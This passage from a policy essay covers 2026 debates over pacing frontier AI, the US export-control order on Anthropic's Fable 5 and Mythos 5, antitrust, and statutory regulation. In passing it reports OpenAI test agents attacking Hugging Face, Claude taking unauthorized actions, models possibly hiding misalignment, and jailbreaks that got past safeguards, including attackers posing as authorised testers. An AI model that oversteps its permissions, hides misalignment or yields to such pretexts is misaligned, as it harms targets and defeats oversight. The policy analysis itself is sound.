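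On 28 July, employees of frontier AI companies published a letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. Willison puts the number of signatures at 1,324, including those of Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Fortune (2026) quotes the signatories as saying that the world lacks the tools to pace AI progress deliberately. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop such tools. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* says they reasoned that no single company or country can slow things down alone. Zvi points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that they did not ask for a slowdown yet.

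In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Amodei called for pacing AI development, by which he means giving companies time to make their models safe, and outside evaluators time to confirm it, without halting training. He cited the Hugging Face attack and the growing ability of AI to build the next generation of AI. He proposed that every frontier company give outside evaluators the kind of access an employee has, and committed Anthropic to doing so. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits on pace, and their governments would seek agreement with authoritarian governments. Alberto notes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind soon expressed support.

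Rivals who agree among themselves to slow down may be breaking the law, however. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* warns that such a deal could count as an agreement between competitors to restrict output. By 20 September, four consumers had sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google under the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law. Stan's *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (2026) reports that their complaint relies on the companies' public statements, including Amodei's remark that coordinating on pace would need an antitrust waiver and Altman's remark that OpenAI would not wait for one. AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) describes the alleged harm as a potential loss to paying subscribers. A coordinated slowdown therefore seems to need the government either to exempt the companies' agreement from antitrust law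 or to order the slowdown itself.

How much government power this argument supports depends on what kind of race the companies are in. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* describes a preprint from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute that models a race between two players. In one outcome, called Trust, both players would rather pause but fear that the other will cheat. In another, called Preemption, both race. Under Trust, having inspectors verify what each company does might be enough. Under Preemption, inspectors would only confirm that everyone was racing, and somebody would have to make the companies stop. The executives' support for a slowdown suggests Trust, but they give up little by supporting one until it begins.

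### What only a state can know and enforce

A developer can check a customer's identity, but an intelligence agency is more likely to know whether the customer works for a foreign military. Companies also need the state's help to protect their models. Anthropic cited a report on the security of model weights by RAND, a research organisation, when explaining its new policy. RAND judged that defending against the world's most capable cyber organisations is "currently not possible" and would probably require help from the national security community.

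Officials know far less about frontier models than the companies that build them, and even the companies can be surprised. In September, Anthropic admitted that its pre-release checks had not shown how badly its models could misbehave. Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, thinks it entirely possible that China is stealing weights from American companies, which would give it fuller access to frontier models than the US government has. In June, officials might have learned from secret intelligence who wanted to misuse Fable 5, but they needed people with direct access to the model to find out what Amazon's jailbreak had unlocked.

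Some officials may already have that experience. The Council on Foreign Relations cites a report that Anthropic had placed half a dozen engineers with the National Security Agency for offensive cyber operations. The agency would learn from such work what the models can do in an attack, and the government would also gain an interest in keeping that ability for itself.

The state can also bind every company in its territory, including unwilling ones. Amodei compares his embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, replies that bank supervisors are effective only because the government can impose serious penalties. Amodei seems to accept much of this. In a passage quoted in The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*, he calls regulation of all US frontier companies the most effective method of pacing because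 it covers the unwilling. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* claims that Washington could require a domestic slowdown today with almost no preparation. But Washington has no such power over laboratories in China.

### Where the defenders disagree

Security officials worry mostly about hostile states, so they want to keep the strongest models away from foreign militaries and keep American companies ahead. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that if China took the lead in AI, "nothing else would matter", according to The New Indian Express. On this view, a control that slowed American training would defeat its own purpose.

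Researchers who fear loss of control, meaning that people could no longer correct or stop an AI system, worry about American companies as well. Wiblin wants developers to slow down while their models are around the human level, to allow time to test the models and check their work. He thinks that without that time, companies will more likely than not build superintelligent systems that can hide their misalignment. This danger begins inside the laboratory. Roughly 95% of the agents in the July incident ran on an internal OpenAI research model, according to Holland & Knight, so an export licence or a review before public release would probably not have prevented the incident.

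Other campaigners want to stop superintelligence from being built. The Center for AI Safety reports that over 50,000 people signed a Future of Life Institute letter on a moratorium. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a permanent ban by law. The group Irreplaceable wants to halt all frontier development and models its campaign on the nuclear freeze movement of the 1980s. The argument for a treaty starts from the premise that a superintelligence nobody could control would endanger every country, whoever built it. If so, no country would benefit from winning the race, and a ban in one country would leave others to build it. A treaty could remove the fear of falling behind if each country could verify that the others were complying.

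That condition is hard to meet. The New Indian Express points to the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963, which left out underground nuclear tests because other countries couldn't detect them from a distance. Later arms agreements capped missiles, which satellites could count. But from outside, a data centre training a new model looks the same as one answering users' questions. Inspectors would probably have to go inside, and officials who worry about espionage are the least likely to let Chinese inspectors into an American laboratory.

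Export controls raise a similar conflict. Wiblin thinks that tighter controls on chips would strengthen the American position if Washington wanted a treaty with China. But in the model in the preprint from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, the trailing player stops racing when it begins to see a catastrophe as worse, and cutting its supply of chips doesn't have that effect. If this is right, sharing reports of AI incidents with Beijing would do more for a treaty than withholding chips, but it would also reveal the weaknesses of American models to the state that security officials fear most. The early signs for a treaty were poor. Amodei had asked for both a slowdown and tighter controls on China, and Alberto notes that the Chinese newspaper Global Times called his plan an attempt to hold back China's AI development.

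Controls on foreign access can also hinder domestic safety work. The June order covered Anthropic's foreign employees, some of whom may have been testing the models for the failures that researchers fear.

### Who would gain from the rules

President Trump responded to Amodei's essay by asking when an industry's leaders had ever sought regulation that would bankrupt them. Critics answer that companies seek rules that hurt their rivals more than themselves. The economist George Stigler argued that industries generally acquire the regulations that govern them. How well this criticism applies depends on the proposal.

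The objection that the companies are serving their own interests is most convincing against the antitrust waiver. The American Conservative points out that the laboratories spend enormous sums to keep up with one another. An agreed slowdown would let them spend less without fear that a more ambitious rival would overtake them. Railway cartels once lobbied for published rates so that no member could secretly undercut the others, and evaluators inside every laboratory could likewise expose any company that broke the agreed pace. The administration dismissed the companies' request as "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request a ruse but still proposes a way to structure safety talks.

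Mandatory testing would have more mixed effects. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) notes that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already have the lawyers, security teams and government contacts to get through a complex certification process, while start-ups and open-source developers would find it much harder. The American Conservative, which opposes Amodei's plan, says that Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years to act as an evaluator. If that figure is right, few start-ups could afford the same. But Amodei's testing proposal would apply only above a threshold of computing power, which would spare companies that train small models. It would hurt newcomers trying to reach the frontier and developers of large open-weight models, who can't recover the cost of testing by being the only seller of access.

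Anthropic says it has never advocated a ban on open-weight models, but it wants a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation, the training of one model on another's answers. It has accused Chinese developers of copying Claude this way. Those developers compete with Anthropic at much lower prices, so it would gain commercially from a crackdown even if the security reasons are sound.

The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) finds that OpenAI's proposal specifies preemption, the power of federal law to override state law, far more fully than the tests and thresholds on which the scheme depends. This could mean that OpenAI mainly wanted relief from state rules, but it is only weak evidence of that motive because tests are also harder to specify than preemption.

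The laboratories would gain much less from other controls. The June order deprived Anthropic of its newest products for more than two weeks. A ban on superintelligence would end the project these companies are working on, though even a freeze would protect the current leaders from being overtaken. And a rule can address a real danger even if a company profits from it. The capture charge is a good reason to keep companies from writing the rules, and Karpf (2026) uses it that way in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*. He agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives make the risks worse, and concludes that Amodei shouldn't set the pace.

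### What the laboratories' own pauses show

OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped some of their work after the summer's incidents without being ordered to, which seems to contradict the claim that competition prevents voluntary restraint. For two weeks, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and earns rewards, on the latest models it planned to release. On 18 August it was still holding back its largest planned reinforcement learning run, and said its new security standards had come at great cost and delayed its research.

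Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes similar steps. The company paused outside cyber tests of unreleased models and, for several weeks, its riskier reinforcement learning environments. Some of these environments were still paused on 31 August. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that Anthropic wanted time to deploy real-time monitoring and strengthen the isolated environments in which its models run. Anthropic had dropped its pledge to pause six months earlier, so a company can evidently pause without a law or even a promise. In April, before the July incidents, it had also frozen changes to its main training environments for about a month and flagged problems in over 10% of them.

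These pauses were easier than the restraint that defenders of control have in mind. Both companies were fixing faults in their own systems that exposed them to break-ins and embarrassment, so pausing served their own interests as well as public safety. They also stopped at around the same time, which limited what either could lose to the other. Stopping for months while a rival kept going, with no incident forcing the decision, would be a harder test.

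Each company also decided what to stop and what evidence it needed before starting again. Outsiders might want a say in those decisions because, according to Anthropic's report, by spring the company was producing training environments faster than its systems could vet them, and its reviewers sometimes wrongly dismissed problems that the automated monitors had flagged. Anthropic distinguishes pacing inside one company, such as its own pauses, from pacing across the field, which it says needs coordination between government and industry.

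Outside checks are arriving slowly. Anthropic, OpenAI and four other companies signed a voluntary accord with President Trump in September. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that on 3 December the companies agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the year, and said they would "aim to" have a board committee review their compliance by 31 January 2027. That date is more than six months after the attack on Hugging Face.

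## The case that such intervention is overbroad and harms innovation

Most critics of the June order accept that AI can help people break into computers. They object to controlling a whole model when nearly everyone uses it lawfully, and to leaving the decision to officials who don't have to explain it. Much of this argument comes from R Street and Cato, two free-market think tanks in Washington, and from network security professionals.

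### Lawful uses far outnumber harmful ones

The same model can write payroll software, summarise case law and check a hospital's network for weaknesses. A control on the model therefore falls mostly on people who pose no danger. The R Street Institute contrasts Fable 5 with the weapons and targeting systems covered by US arms-export rules, which have few, easily identified makers and buyers. The day after the order, the Cato Institute (2026) pointed out that Anthropic had made Fable 5 widely available because of its added safeguards. Those safeguards already separated dangerous requests from harmless ones, though imperfectly, and the licence requirement did not.

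Shutting down a model to stop a few attackers can be justified even if it has many users, because one attack can cost more than many people gain. Suppose a model has 100 million users, a shutdown costs each of them $5, and one user in 100,000 is an attacker. The shutdown then costs $500 million and stops 1,000 attackers. It is worthwhile only if it prevents an average of more than $500,000 of damage per attacker, excluding damage they could have done with another model.

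Defenders of control think the damage could easily be that large. The Civitas Institute cites tests of Mythos and GPT-5.5 in which Britain's AI Security Institute found that an attacker with little skill could use either model to carry out extensive cyberattacks. Civitas adds that bank and hospital operators are not ready for such attacks. CEPA, a transatlantic policy think tank, replies that the government overstated how much the Mythos models added to the risk, and that AI rules tend to go wrong when officials act on hypothetical dangers.

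### Export controls on a cloud service

R Street argues that export controls work only when officials can inspect something physical. With ordinary goods, they can track serial numbers, assess how securely a buyer stores the item, and visit later to check that it is still there. They can't do this with a model that runs in the cloud. A user signs up with an email address and a form that doesn't ask for nationality. A commercial virtual private network, which routes traffic through another place, easily disguises the user's location. An American with a lawful account can also pass the model's answers to anyone. The rule on deemed exports made compliance even harder, because a location check can't exclude a foreign engineer who works in Anthropic's San Francisco office.

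In *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026), Michael Aaron Cody considers a counterexample, computer chips. He grants that limits on chipmaking equipment have slowed China's progress, but argues that chips are heavy, come from a few manufacturers and are hard to smuggle in bulk, whereas a trained model is a file that someone can send in seconds.

That comparison fits stolen or open-weight models better than it fits Fable 5, whose weights Anthropic never gave to customers. Access could be cut off at the physical servers that ran the model, and by midnight on the day of Lutnick's letter both models were offline worldwide. Commerce also has long experience controlling software. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* notes that BIS has regulated exports of encryption tools for decades, though that alone doesn't show how well those controls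 worked.

The June control was very hard to enforce as written, by allowing Americans in and keeping foreigners out, but easy to enforce by shutting down access for everyone. R Street's argument is therefore more persuasive about breadth than about enforcement, because a company that can't tell which users a control covers will apply it to all of them.

Defenders can answer that companies could learn to check their users' nationality. Banks already verify their customers under know-your-customer rules. R Street objects that those rules come from a law against money laundering and don't legally apply to AI companies, but Congress could change that. After the order, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised AI developers and their customers to consider whether they needed nationality checks. Commerce found a simpler method two weeks later, when it approved organisations instead of checking individuals.

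Identity checks would still do little against a skilled impostor. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a group it believed to be backed by the Chinese state had used its coding tool, Claude Code, against about 30 companies and government bodies. Anthropic estimated that the AI carried out 80 to 90% of the tactical work. The attackers got past its safeguards by posing as a cybersecurity firm doing authorised tests, and Cody concludes that no export restriction could have prevented this. But the case also helps his opponents, because it appears to show a foreign state using an American model for espionage, and Anthropic could study the campaign in such detail presumably because it ran the model on machines it could monitor.

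Graylin and Rosenwasser make a broader version of the argument in Lawfare, a national security publication. They think that export controls cannot stop frontier AI from spreading, but that the United States could regulate AI better at home without stifling competition.

### The security leaders' letter

The open letter of 14 June to Lutnick and Cairncross came from a group led by Alex Stamos, Facebook's former chief security officer. It had over 40 signatures that evening, according to Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026), and more than 50 by the time of Turner's *Cyber Leaders Warn Anthropic Ban Could Weaken Defenders*. SC Media later counted 126 signatories, including at least 26 current and former heads of security and 21 chief executives. The signatories included Joe Levy, who runs the security company Sophos; Abhishek Arya, a Google engineer who founded a project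 that hunts for bugs in open-source software; and Vinh Nguyen, former chief responsible AI officer at the National Security Agency.

The signatories argued that the jailbreak had only enabled secure code review, in which a programmer looks for flaws to fix them, and they did not consider this an offensive capability. Like Anthropic, they said that other models could do the same work. They estimated that Chinese open-weight models were only months behind the best American ones, and thought the Chinese government probably had better models in private. If they were right, the order slowed American defenders without making their most serious opponents any less capable. The signatories were open to regulation, but wanted it to be based on scientific evidence and a democratic process, with restrictions used only "to the minimal extent necessary" for public safety.

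Stamos told Axios that officials seemed to have been alarmed by Fable 5's ability to write a proof of concept, a demonstration that someone can exploit a flaw. Attackers can use one as a blueprint, but defenders use it to understand what they need to protect. He said only the Mythos models could turn such demonstrations into fully autonomous attacks. This is a good argument for releasing Fable 5, but the letter also asked the government to release Mythos 5, and his argument does little to support that.

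Katie Moussouris read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request and described it in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. The researchers had asked the model to repair code containing known or deliberately planted flaws, then needed several manual steps to turn its output into scripts that tested the repairs. Defenders find flaws, fix them and test the fixes every day. Moussouris concluded that Anthropic could not remove the behaviour without making the model worse at defence.

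Moussouris had seen a similar mistake before. In 2013 the Wassenaar Arrangement, an export control agreement among 41 countries, added controls on "intrusion software" that were worded so broadly that they also covered people who report vulnerabilities or respond to break-ins. She served on the US expert group that spent years renegotiating the text and won exemptions for defensive work.

Even some people who disliked the order criticized the letter. Davi Ottenheimer, a security veteran who opposed the controls, accused some signatories of playing down abilities in Mythos that they had earlier described as a threat. Zack Korman, co-founder of the AI security start-up Embroidery, said the letter contradicted itself and that most defenders had no access to Mythos anyway, because Anthropic reserved it for Project Glasswing. The signatories complained that the order had taken the best models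 from defenders, but they also wrote that Fable 5's strict guardrails had become a joke among security professionals on launch day. Losing a model that refuses much of their work would presumably have hurt defenders less.

A defender of control could also reply that the letter understates the importance of timing. An attacker needs only one unrepaired flaw, while a hospital or bank has to find and repair many, often in systems it can't easily take offline. In August, OpenAI's open letter *A call for collective action on cyber defense* described "a limited window" before AI-enabled attacks became far more widespread. If that is right, there is a case for giving defenders a strong model some time before the public.

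But Glasswing was already doing this, and the June order interrupted it. Cody writes that the programme had found over 10,000 serious vulnerabilities before the shutdown, most of them presumably with the earlier Mythos Preview, since Mythos 5 was only three days old. Commerce's list of approved organisations on 26 June fitted the argument much better, although a list of that length leaves out most of the people who find and fix bugs. Moussouris continued to object after Fable 5 returned, blaming "trigger-happy guardrails" in a later post for blocking defenders, so in her view part of the harm outlasted the controls.

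### Would the June standard halt every release?

Anthropic rejected the idea that one narrow jailbreak should be enough to recall a product with hundreds of millions of users. It wrote on 12 June that if the government applied this standard to everyone, it "would essentially halt all new model deployments" by frontier developers. That prediction holds only if every new model has a narrow jailbreak that somebody will find, and any such jailbreak justifies a recall, however little it unlocks.

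The claim that every model has narrow jailbreaks is well supported. Anthropic says every safeguard in the industry is vulnerable to them, and many outside security experts agree. R Street compares jailbreaks to the flaws that engineers routinely patch in all software. So many people try to jailbreak widely used models that someone will probably succeed before long.

It is much less clear that officials thought any jailbreak was enough. Lutnick's letter contained no such standard. An official told Axios that other models on the market posed less risk because they did not exceed Mythos's capabilities. That implied a different standard, under which a jailbreak matters when the jailbroken model can do more than its competitors. GPT-5.5 could then stay on sale even if somebody jailbroke it, but a jailbroken new model from any company that surpassed Mythos could not. This would still be a severe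 rule, since frontier developers compete over their most advanced releases, but it is narrower than the one Anthropic described.

By July the government was applying neither version strictly. Fable 5 returned with a new classifier aimed at one technique, and GPT-5.6 went on general release although no expert would have called it impossible to jailbreak. These releases don't refute Anthropic's warning, which was conditional, but they suggest that officials either never published the standard they used in June or applied it only once.

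A defender of control might also cite Anthropic's own prediction, in the same statement, that somebody would probably find a universal jailbreak for such models eventually. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share an underlying model, so only the safeguards keep the public from using Mythos 5's abilities. If those safeguards will probably fail one day, a cautious official could reasonably want to limit the model to vetted users until defenders have had time to prepare. Anthropic answers that its several layers of defence make jailbreaks either narrow or very resource-intensive, and help it to catch the ones that succeed. It also began keeping Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days so that it could investigate, and admits that this policy has lost it some goodwill. The company itself estimates that the remaining risk is comparable to that of models already in use.

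### The cost of unpredictable orders

A developer can plan around a fixed review period, but not around an order that arrives without notice. R Street says the president dropped a planned 90-day review of new models after industry leaders complained that it would slow them down against China. Executive Order 14409 made the review voluntary and shortened it to 30 days. Agencies had until 1 August to design the framework, according to the Atlantic Council, and Commerce acted against Anthropic ten days after the president signed the order. The executive order gave companies little reason to expect an export control, though some sources say officials had warned Anthropic that its launch would be a test case.

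Time offline hurts developers because frontier models are quickly surpassed. If a model leads the market for six months, the 18 days that Fable 5 spent offline amount to a tenth of its lead. Shutdowns also hurt customers, whom Greenberg Traurig advised to examine how deeply they had built such models into their products and how they would keep working without them. A customer who pays for a second supplier as insurance has less to spend on the first. Mayer Brown expected the uncertainty to extend to cloud computing generally, and CEPA thought foreign customers were right to doubt the reliability of American suppliers.

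The Economist's *America should not imprison frontier AI* objects to the bargaining that replaced fixed rules. It argues that elected leaders should decide how much risk the country will tolerate, then leave industry bodies to evaluate the models under government supervision, as in finance and electric power. Juan Londoño, a technology analyst at Cato, had warned in the *Washington Examiner* in May that controls would also tend to accumulate, because more powerful models will always bring additional risks. A government that tightens its rules in response to this year's models is therefore likely to impose harsher ones next year.

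People who fear advanced AI would see that last point as a reason to support the controls, since they want safeguards to become stricter as models become more dangerous. They could also answer that much of the uncertainty came from the lack of binding rules. Mandatory testing with published criteria and a deadline would be stricter than the voluntary framework but easier to plan for. Critics have described how unpredictability could discourage investment but have not yet measured whether it did. OpenAI still began previewing GPT-5.6 two weeks after the order against its rival.

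### Use against disfavoured companies

R Street's longest-term worry is that the June order created a "kill-switch" for American AI laboratories. In its view, now that one administration has used export law this way, any later one can do the same to any company it finds inconvenient without first having to show harm, and this precedent will outlast the dispute over Fable 5.

The treatment of Anthropic gives this worry some support. The government did not act against GPT-5.5, although Anthropic had found that the model could identify the same vulnerabilities, and Cody argues that this gave OpenAI an advantage. The administration was already in court with Anthropic over the Pentagon's "supply chain risk" label. The digital rights group EFF calls the sanctions in that earlier dispute unconstitutional retaliation and regards the export controls as a further step. Senator Mark Warner, quoted by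 CyberScoop, said the administration had repeatedly been willing to weaken other export controls and was openly hostile to Anthropic. He said this raised serious questions about whether national security was the real reason for the controls.

However, two weeks later the White House also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6, so its concerns were not confined to one company. There was also a plausible technical reason to treat the models differently. Cody mentions a test by Britain's AI Security Institute that simulated a 32-step attack on a corporate network. GPT-5.5 completed it in one of ten attempts, and Mythos Preview had succeeded more often. Yet OpenAI received a request while Anthropic received an order backed by criminal penalties, and nobody outside the government can tell how much of that difference was due to the models.

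The argument from selective use doesn't require proof of a bad motive. If officials publish no criteria, a company can't show that it met them, and the officials can't show that they treated its rivals the same way. Londoño (2026), in *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI*, suggests that this arrangement might be worse than an "FDA for AI", an agency that would approve models as the Food and Drug Administration approves medicines. He fears that companies will submit to "voluntary" reviews because they expect retaliation if they refuse.

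Defenders of emergency powers usually answer that courts can correct abuses. The Pentagon dispute partly supports this, because a judge issued a preliminary injunction against sanctions that EFF says would have cost Anthropic hundreds of millions of dollars. The June controls, however, ended in less than three weeks, far less time than most lawsuits take. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, also found the legal authority for the controls plausible, so Anthropic might have lost a challenge to them.

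Some critics of regulation had limited sympathy for Anthropic. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's head of AI research, blamed Amodei's "fear mongering" for the June order, according to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*. Adam Thierer of R Street wrote that the company had "relentlessly raised the regulatory temperature in Washington". Anthropic and R Street both opposed the order, but Anthropic wants Congress to pass strong rules for frontier models and R Street wants far fewer rules.

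### Existing law and light federal rules

In testimony to the House Judiciary Committee, Thierer contrasted Europe's "regulate-first" approach with America's "try-first" approach, which lets people build and sell a technology without permission and uses the law against those who misuse it. Another R Street Institute paper recommends that Congress extend to AI the policy it adopted for the internet in the mid-1990s, while protecting against harmful uses such as malicious deepfakes and avoiding new rules that duplicate existing ones. For example, breaking into a hospital's computers is already a crime, with or without help from an AI model.

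The main objection is that punishing someone after a catastrophe doesn't undo it. The Fox News opinion article *AI raises the stakes for national security* (2026) says that national security "requires prevention, not punishment after the fact", and that only the federal government has the classified knowledge needed to prevent the worst harms. Some accidents also involve no customer misuse, as when OpenAI's own test agents attacked Hugging Face in July. Ball and Ramakrishnan (Carnegie Endowment, 2025) had warned that regulating uses may miss the most distinctive risks of frontier development.

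Liability has practical problems even for smaller harms. Lorica (2026), in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, is sympathetic to the critics. He thinks an AI catastrophe is unlikely and would by default apply existing law sector by sector. But he asks how a court would separate a fault in a model from a mistake by the company that deployed it, and how insurers would price risks with almost no historical data. He ends up supporting preventive measures that go well beyond existing law, including security requirements for training, reports of serious incidents and short delays for safety testing.

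Cato has also moved somewhat towards prevention. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, written after the November elections, Londoño (2026) expects many members of the new Congress to want heavy regulation. The president prefers a light touch and could veto any bill, so Londoño sees room for a narrow one. It would set a clear threshold for catastrophic risk, limit the executive's powers, and require officials who wanted to shut down a model to argue for it before a judge.

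A month earlier, Londoño (2026), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, had added the condition that a federal law must replace state rules, because a patchwork of them is costly and confusing. Matt Schruers, head of the trade group Computer and Communications Industry Association, also asks for one national standard and says that conflicting rules burden small businesses most. In *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, Keith (2026) reports a reply from Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator in Utah, who would leave catastrophic risks that cross state lines to the federal government. But he objects to a provision in the proposed Frontier AI Act that would override state laws for three years, which he called "a lifetime in AI."

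The requirement to go before a judge would have changed the events of June more than anything else in Londoño's plan. Commerce would have had to state, in a closed hearing if necessary, what foreign users could do with Fable 5 that they couldn't do with GPT-5.5. Judges can issue emergency orders within hours, so the delay could have been short. But if attackers were already using a model against a power grid, even a few hours could be too long, and Congress would probably have to let officials act first and justify themselves afterwards. That exception could allow the June order again unless Congress also set a short deadline for the hearing and said what officials must prove.

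## The case for control by statute, and whether the June order was lawful

Advocates of statutory control would let officials block a dangerous release, but only under a law that sets out what makes a model too dangerous, who decides, and how a company can appeal. They also ask whether Commerce had the legal power to issue its June order, a question no court has decided.

### Why the form of an order matters

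Anthropic holds this view itself, and Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, points out that Amodei called for a power to block releases just days before Lutnick's letter. Amodei wanted officials to rely on "third-party assessment" and asked for protection against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions". The government then blocked two of Anthropic's models without publishing an assessment or a standard for making one. Altman expressed a similar view about the limits placed on GPT-5.6. *US Lifts Export Ban on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable* (Outlook Business, 2026) quotes him as saying that extensive safety testing "is not a bad idea", but that he disliked "the government picking the customers".

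An order can take the wrong form even if the danger is real. Suppose officials were right that Amazon's jailbreak gave foreign attackers a serious weapon. A private letter to Anthropic still left other developers unaware of the weakness, so they could release models that shared it. Anthropic had to guess which repair would satisfy the government. When the controls ended, outsiders couldn't tell whether the danger had passed or the government had got what it wanted in the talks. A published standard would have been fairer to Anthropic and given better protection against the danger.

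Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) asked Commerce to explain the threat publicly, say what would end it, and say whether other models were likely to have the same problem. But it conceded that Commerce might have no tool except one-off private orders unless the government was willing to consider broader safety rules. Froman (2026), president of the Council on Foreign Relations, draws the same conclusion in *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance*. He thinks it hardly matters which grievance set off the June order. He argues that without a law on AI, officials can regulate AI companies only through "ad hoc legal contortions", such as export controls and supply-chain designations.

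Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026), in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, say that a government builds up regulatory debt when it stretches old laws to cover new technologies. They compare this to the shortcuts programmers take to meet a deadline, each of which makes the next change harder until the team has to stop and rebuild. They also cite two legal scholars, Timothy Meyer and Ganesh Sitaraman, who call this way of governing "presidential regulation" and consider it less transparent, accountable and stable than statutes or ordinary agency rules.

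The June order fits that description well. National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* notes that nothing about it appeared in the Federal Register, where the government publishes its rules. Within three weeks, Commerce had narrowed the control and then withdrawn it.

Ramzanali and Lenhart want Congress to create an expert agency that would enforce rules on safety testing, transparency, competition and data protection. They doubt that an industry body could do the job alone. FINRA, which polices American stockbrokers and is a popular model among AI executives, enforces laws that Congress passed and answers to a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission. An AI version would have no such laws to enforce and no such agency overseeing it.

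Defenders of the June order can reply that statutes are slow. Is-informed letters let Commerce act at once, without first publishing a draft rule and inviting comments. Ramzanali and Lenhart's history of privacy law supports this reply. Congress wrote fair-information principles into the Privacy Act of 1974 but applied them only to federal agencies. In 1988 it protected video rental records after a reporter obtained those of a Supreme Court nominee. Officials who believe a model is dangerous today have little reason to expect a good AI statute soon. Still, the need for speed doesn't excuse Commerce from giving its reasons afterward, and a statute could include an emergency exception that lets it act first.

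People who agree that there should be a statute also disagree about how strict it should be. According to Ramzanali and Lenhart, Anthropic privately shared a draft bill with lawmakers, and critics thought it set the threshold for blocking a model so high that the government might never use the power. Anthropic has since promised to rewrite parts of the bill.

### The two provisions in Lutnick's letter

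Commerce normally uses is-informed letters on a much smaller scale. According to Just Security, the department has fairly regularly sent them to American companies that export chips and chipmaking equipment to China, requiring licences to deal with particular customers who might be involved in weapons of mass destruction. The letters are private and often precede a broader public rule.

Lutnick cited two legal provisions in the letter to Anthropic. One was 50 U.S.C. 4817(b)(1), part of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets Commerce set interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies that are essential to national security. A new frontier model plausibly fits that description, and the power isn't limited to one kind of foreign user. But the power is to control exports, and as Harvard Law Review points out, nothing in the provision establishes that using a model over the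 internet is an export.

The other provision, 15 C.F.R. 744.22, is part of the Export Administration Regulations, which BIS administers. It lets Commerce require a licence for specific exports if there is an unacceptable risk that they will reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. Lutnick's letter imposed a requirement that covered foreign persons everywhere. The regulations define these as people who are neither US citizens nor lawful permanent residents, along with organisations incorporated abroad. The requirement therefore also applied to people with no connection to military intelligence or to the listed countries.

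The government could answer that an online service is easy to reach from another country. A Chinese intelligence officer might sign up through a company in Canada, so there is some risk of diversion wherever Anthropic has customers. The law firm Mayer Brown, in a briefing republished by Mondaq (2026), accepts that the fear of foreign military-intelligence use had some basis in the public record, given what the models could reportedly do. But the same reasoning would justify a worldwide ban on almost anything sold online, and the list of countries in 744.22 would no longer limit where the controls apply.

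The order also restricted foreigners inside the United States more broadly than earlier controls had. In ChinaTalk's *Emergency Pod*, Chris McGuire, a former State Department and White House official, recalled that the Biden administration had generally exempted deemed exports from its controls on emerging technology because it worried about the effect on American businesses.

Commerce could in principle have put the models on its public list of controlled items instead. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 had done this for model weights. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced it was rescinding the rule, which it said had "stifled American innovation", and stopped enforcing it. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), the formal rescission came only with the chip rule of November 2026. So when Lutnick wrote to Anthropic, Commerce still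 had a control on weights in its regulations but had chosen not to enforce it. Enforcing it would have revived a policy the administration had condemned, and would not have affected ordinary customers, who never receive the weights.

### Whether answering a prompt releases the model

For its theory to work, Commerce must show that the model is "technology" in the legal sense and that the people it wants to exclude receive that technology.

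The statute defines technology as information "necessary for the development, production or use" of some product, software or other technology. Weights fit this fairly well, because nobody can run a model without them. But Lutnick named the models themselves, and Mayer Brown's Mondaq briefing notes that he didn't identify any product for which they were necessary. The definition in the regulations includes the word "models", but it has since at least 1996, long before anyone could have meant a system like Fable 5.

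It is harder to show that customers receive the technology. A deemed export requires a "release" of technology or source code (the instructions a programmer writes). BIS explained in a 2016 rule that seeing an item briefly is not necessarily a release, and that "theoretical or potential access" doesn't count because it doesn't reveal the technology. Fable 5's customers see only its answers. Harvard Law Review calls it "a considerable stretch" to treat an answer as a release of the model. It concludes that if an answer isn't a release, Commerce had no authority over foreign users inside the United States.

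The order covered several groups at once, and the law fits some of them better than others.

| Who lost access | What Commerce would have to show | How well the law fits |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's foreign staff who work with the weights | That the weights are controlled technology | Best, because they handle the weights directly |
| Foreign customers living in the United States | That an answer releases the model | Poorly, because they see only the answer |
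| Customers abroad | That remote use sends the model out of the country | Poorly, because Anthropic sends them no weights |
| Anyone who gets a dangerous answer | That the answer is itself controlled technology | Plausibly for some answers, though Lutnick named none |

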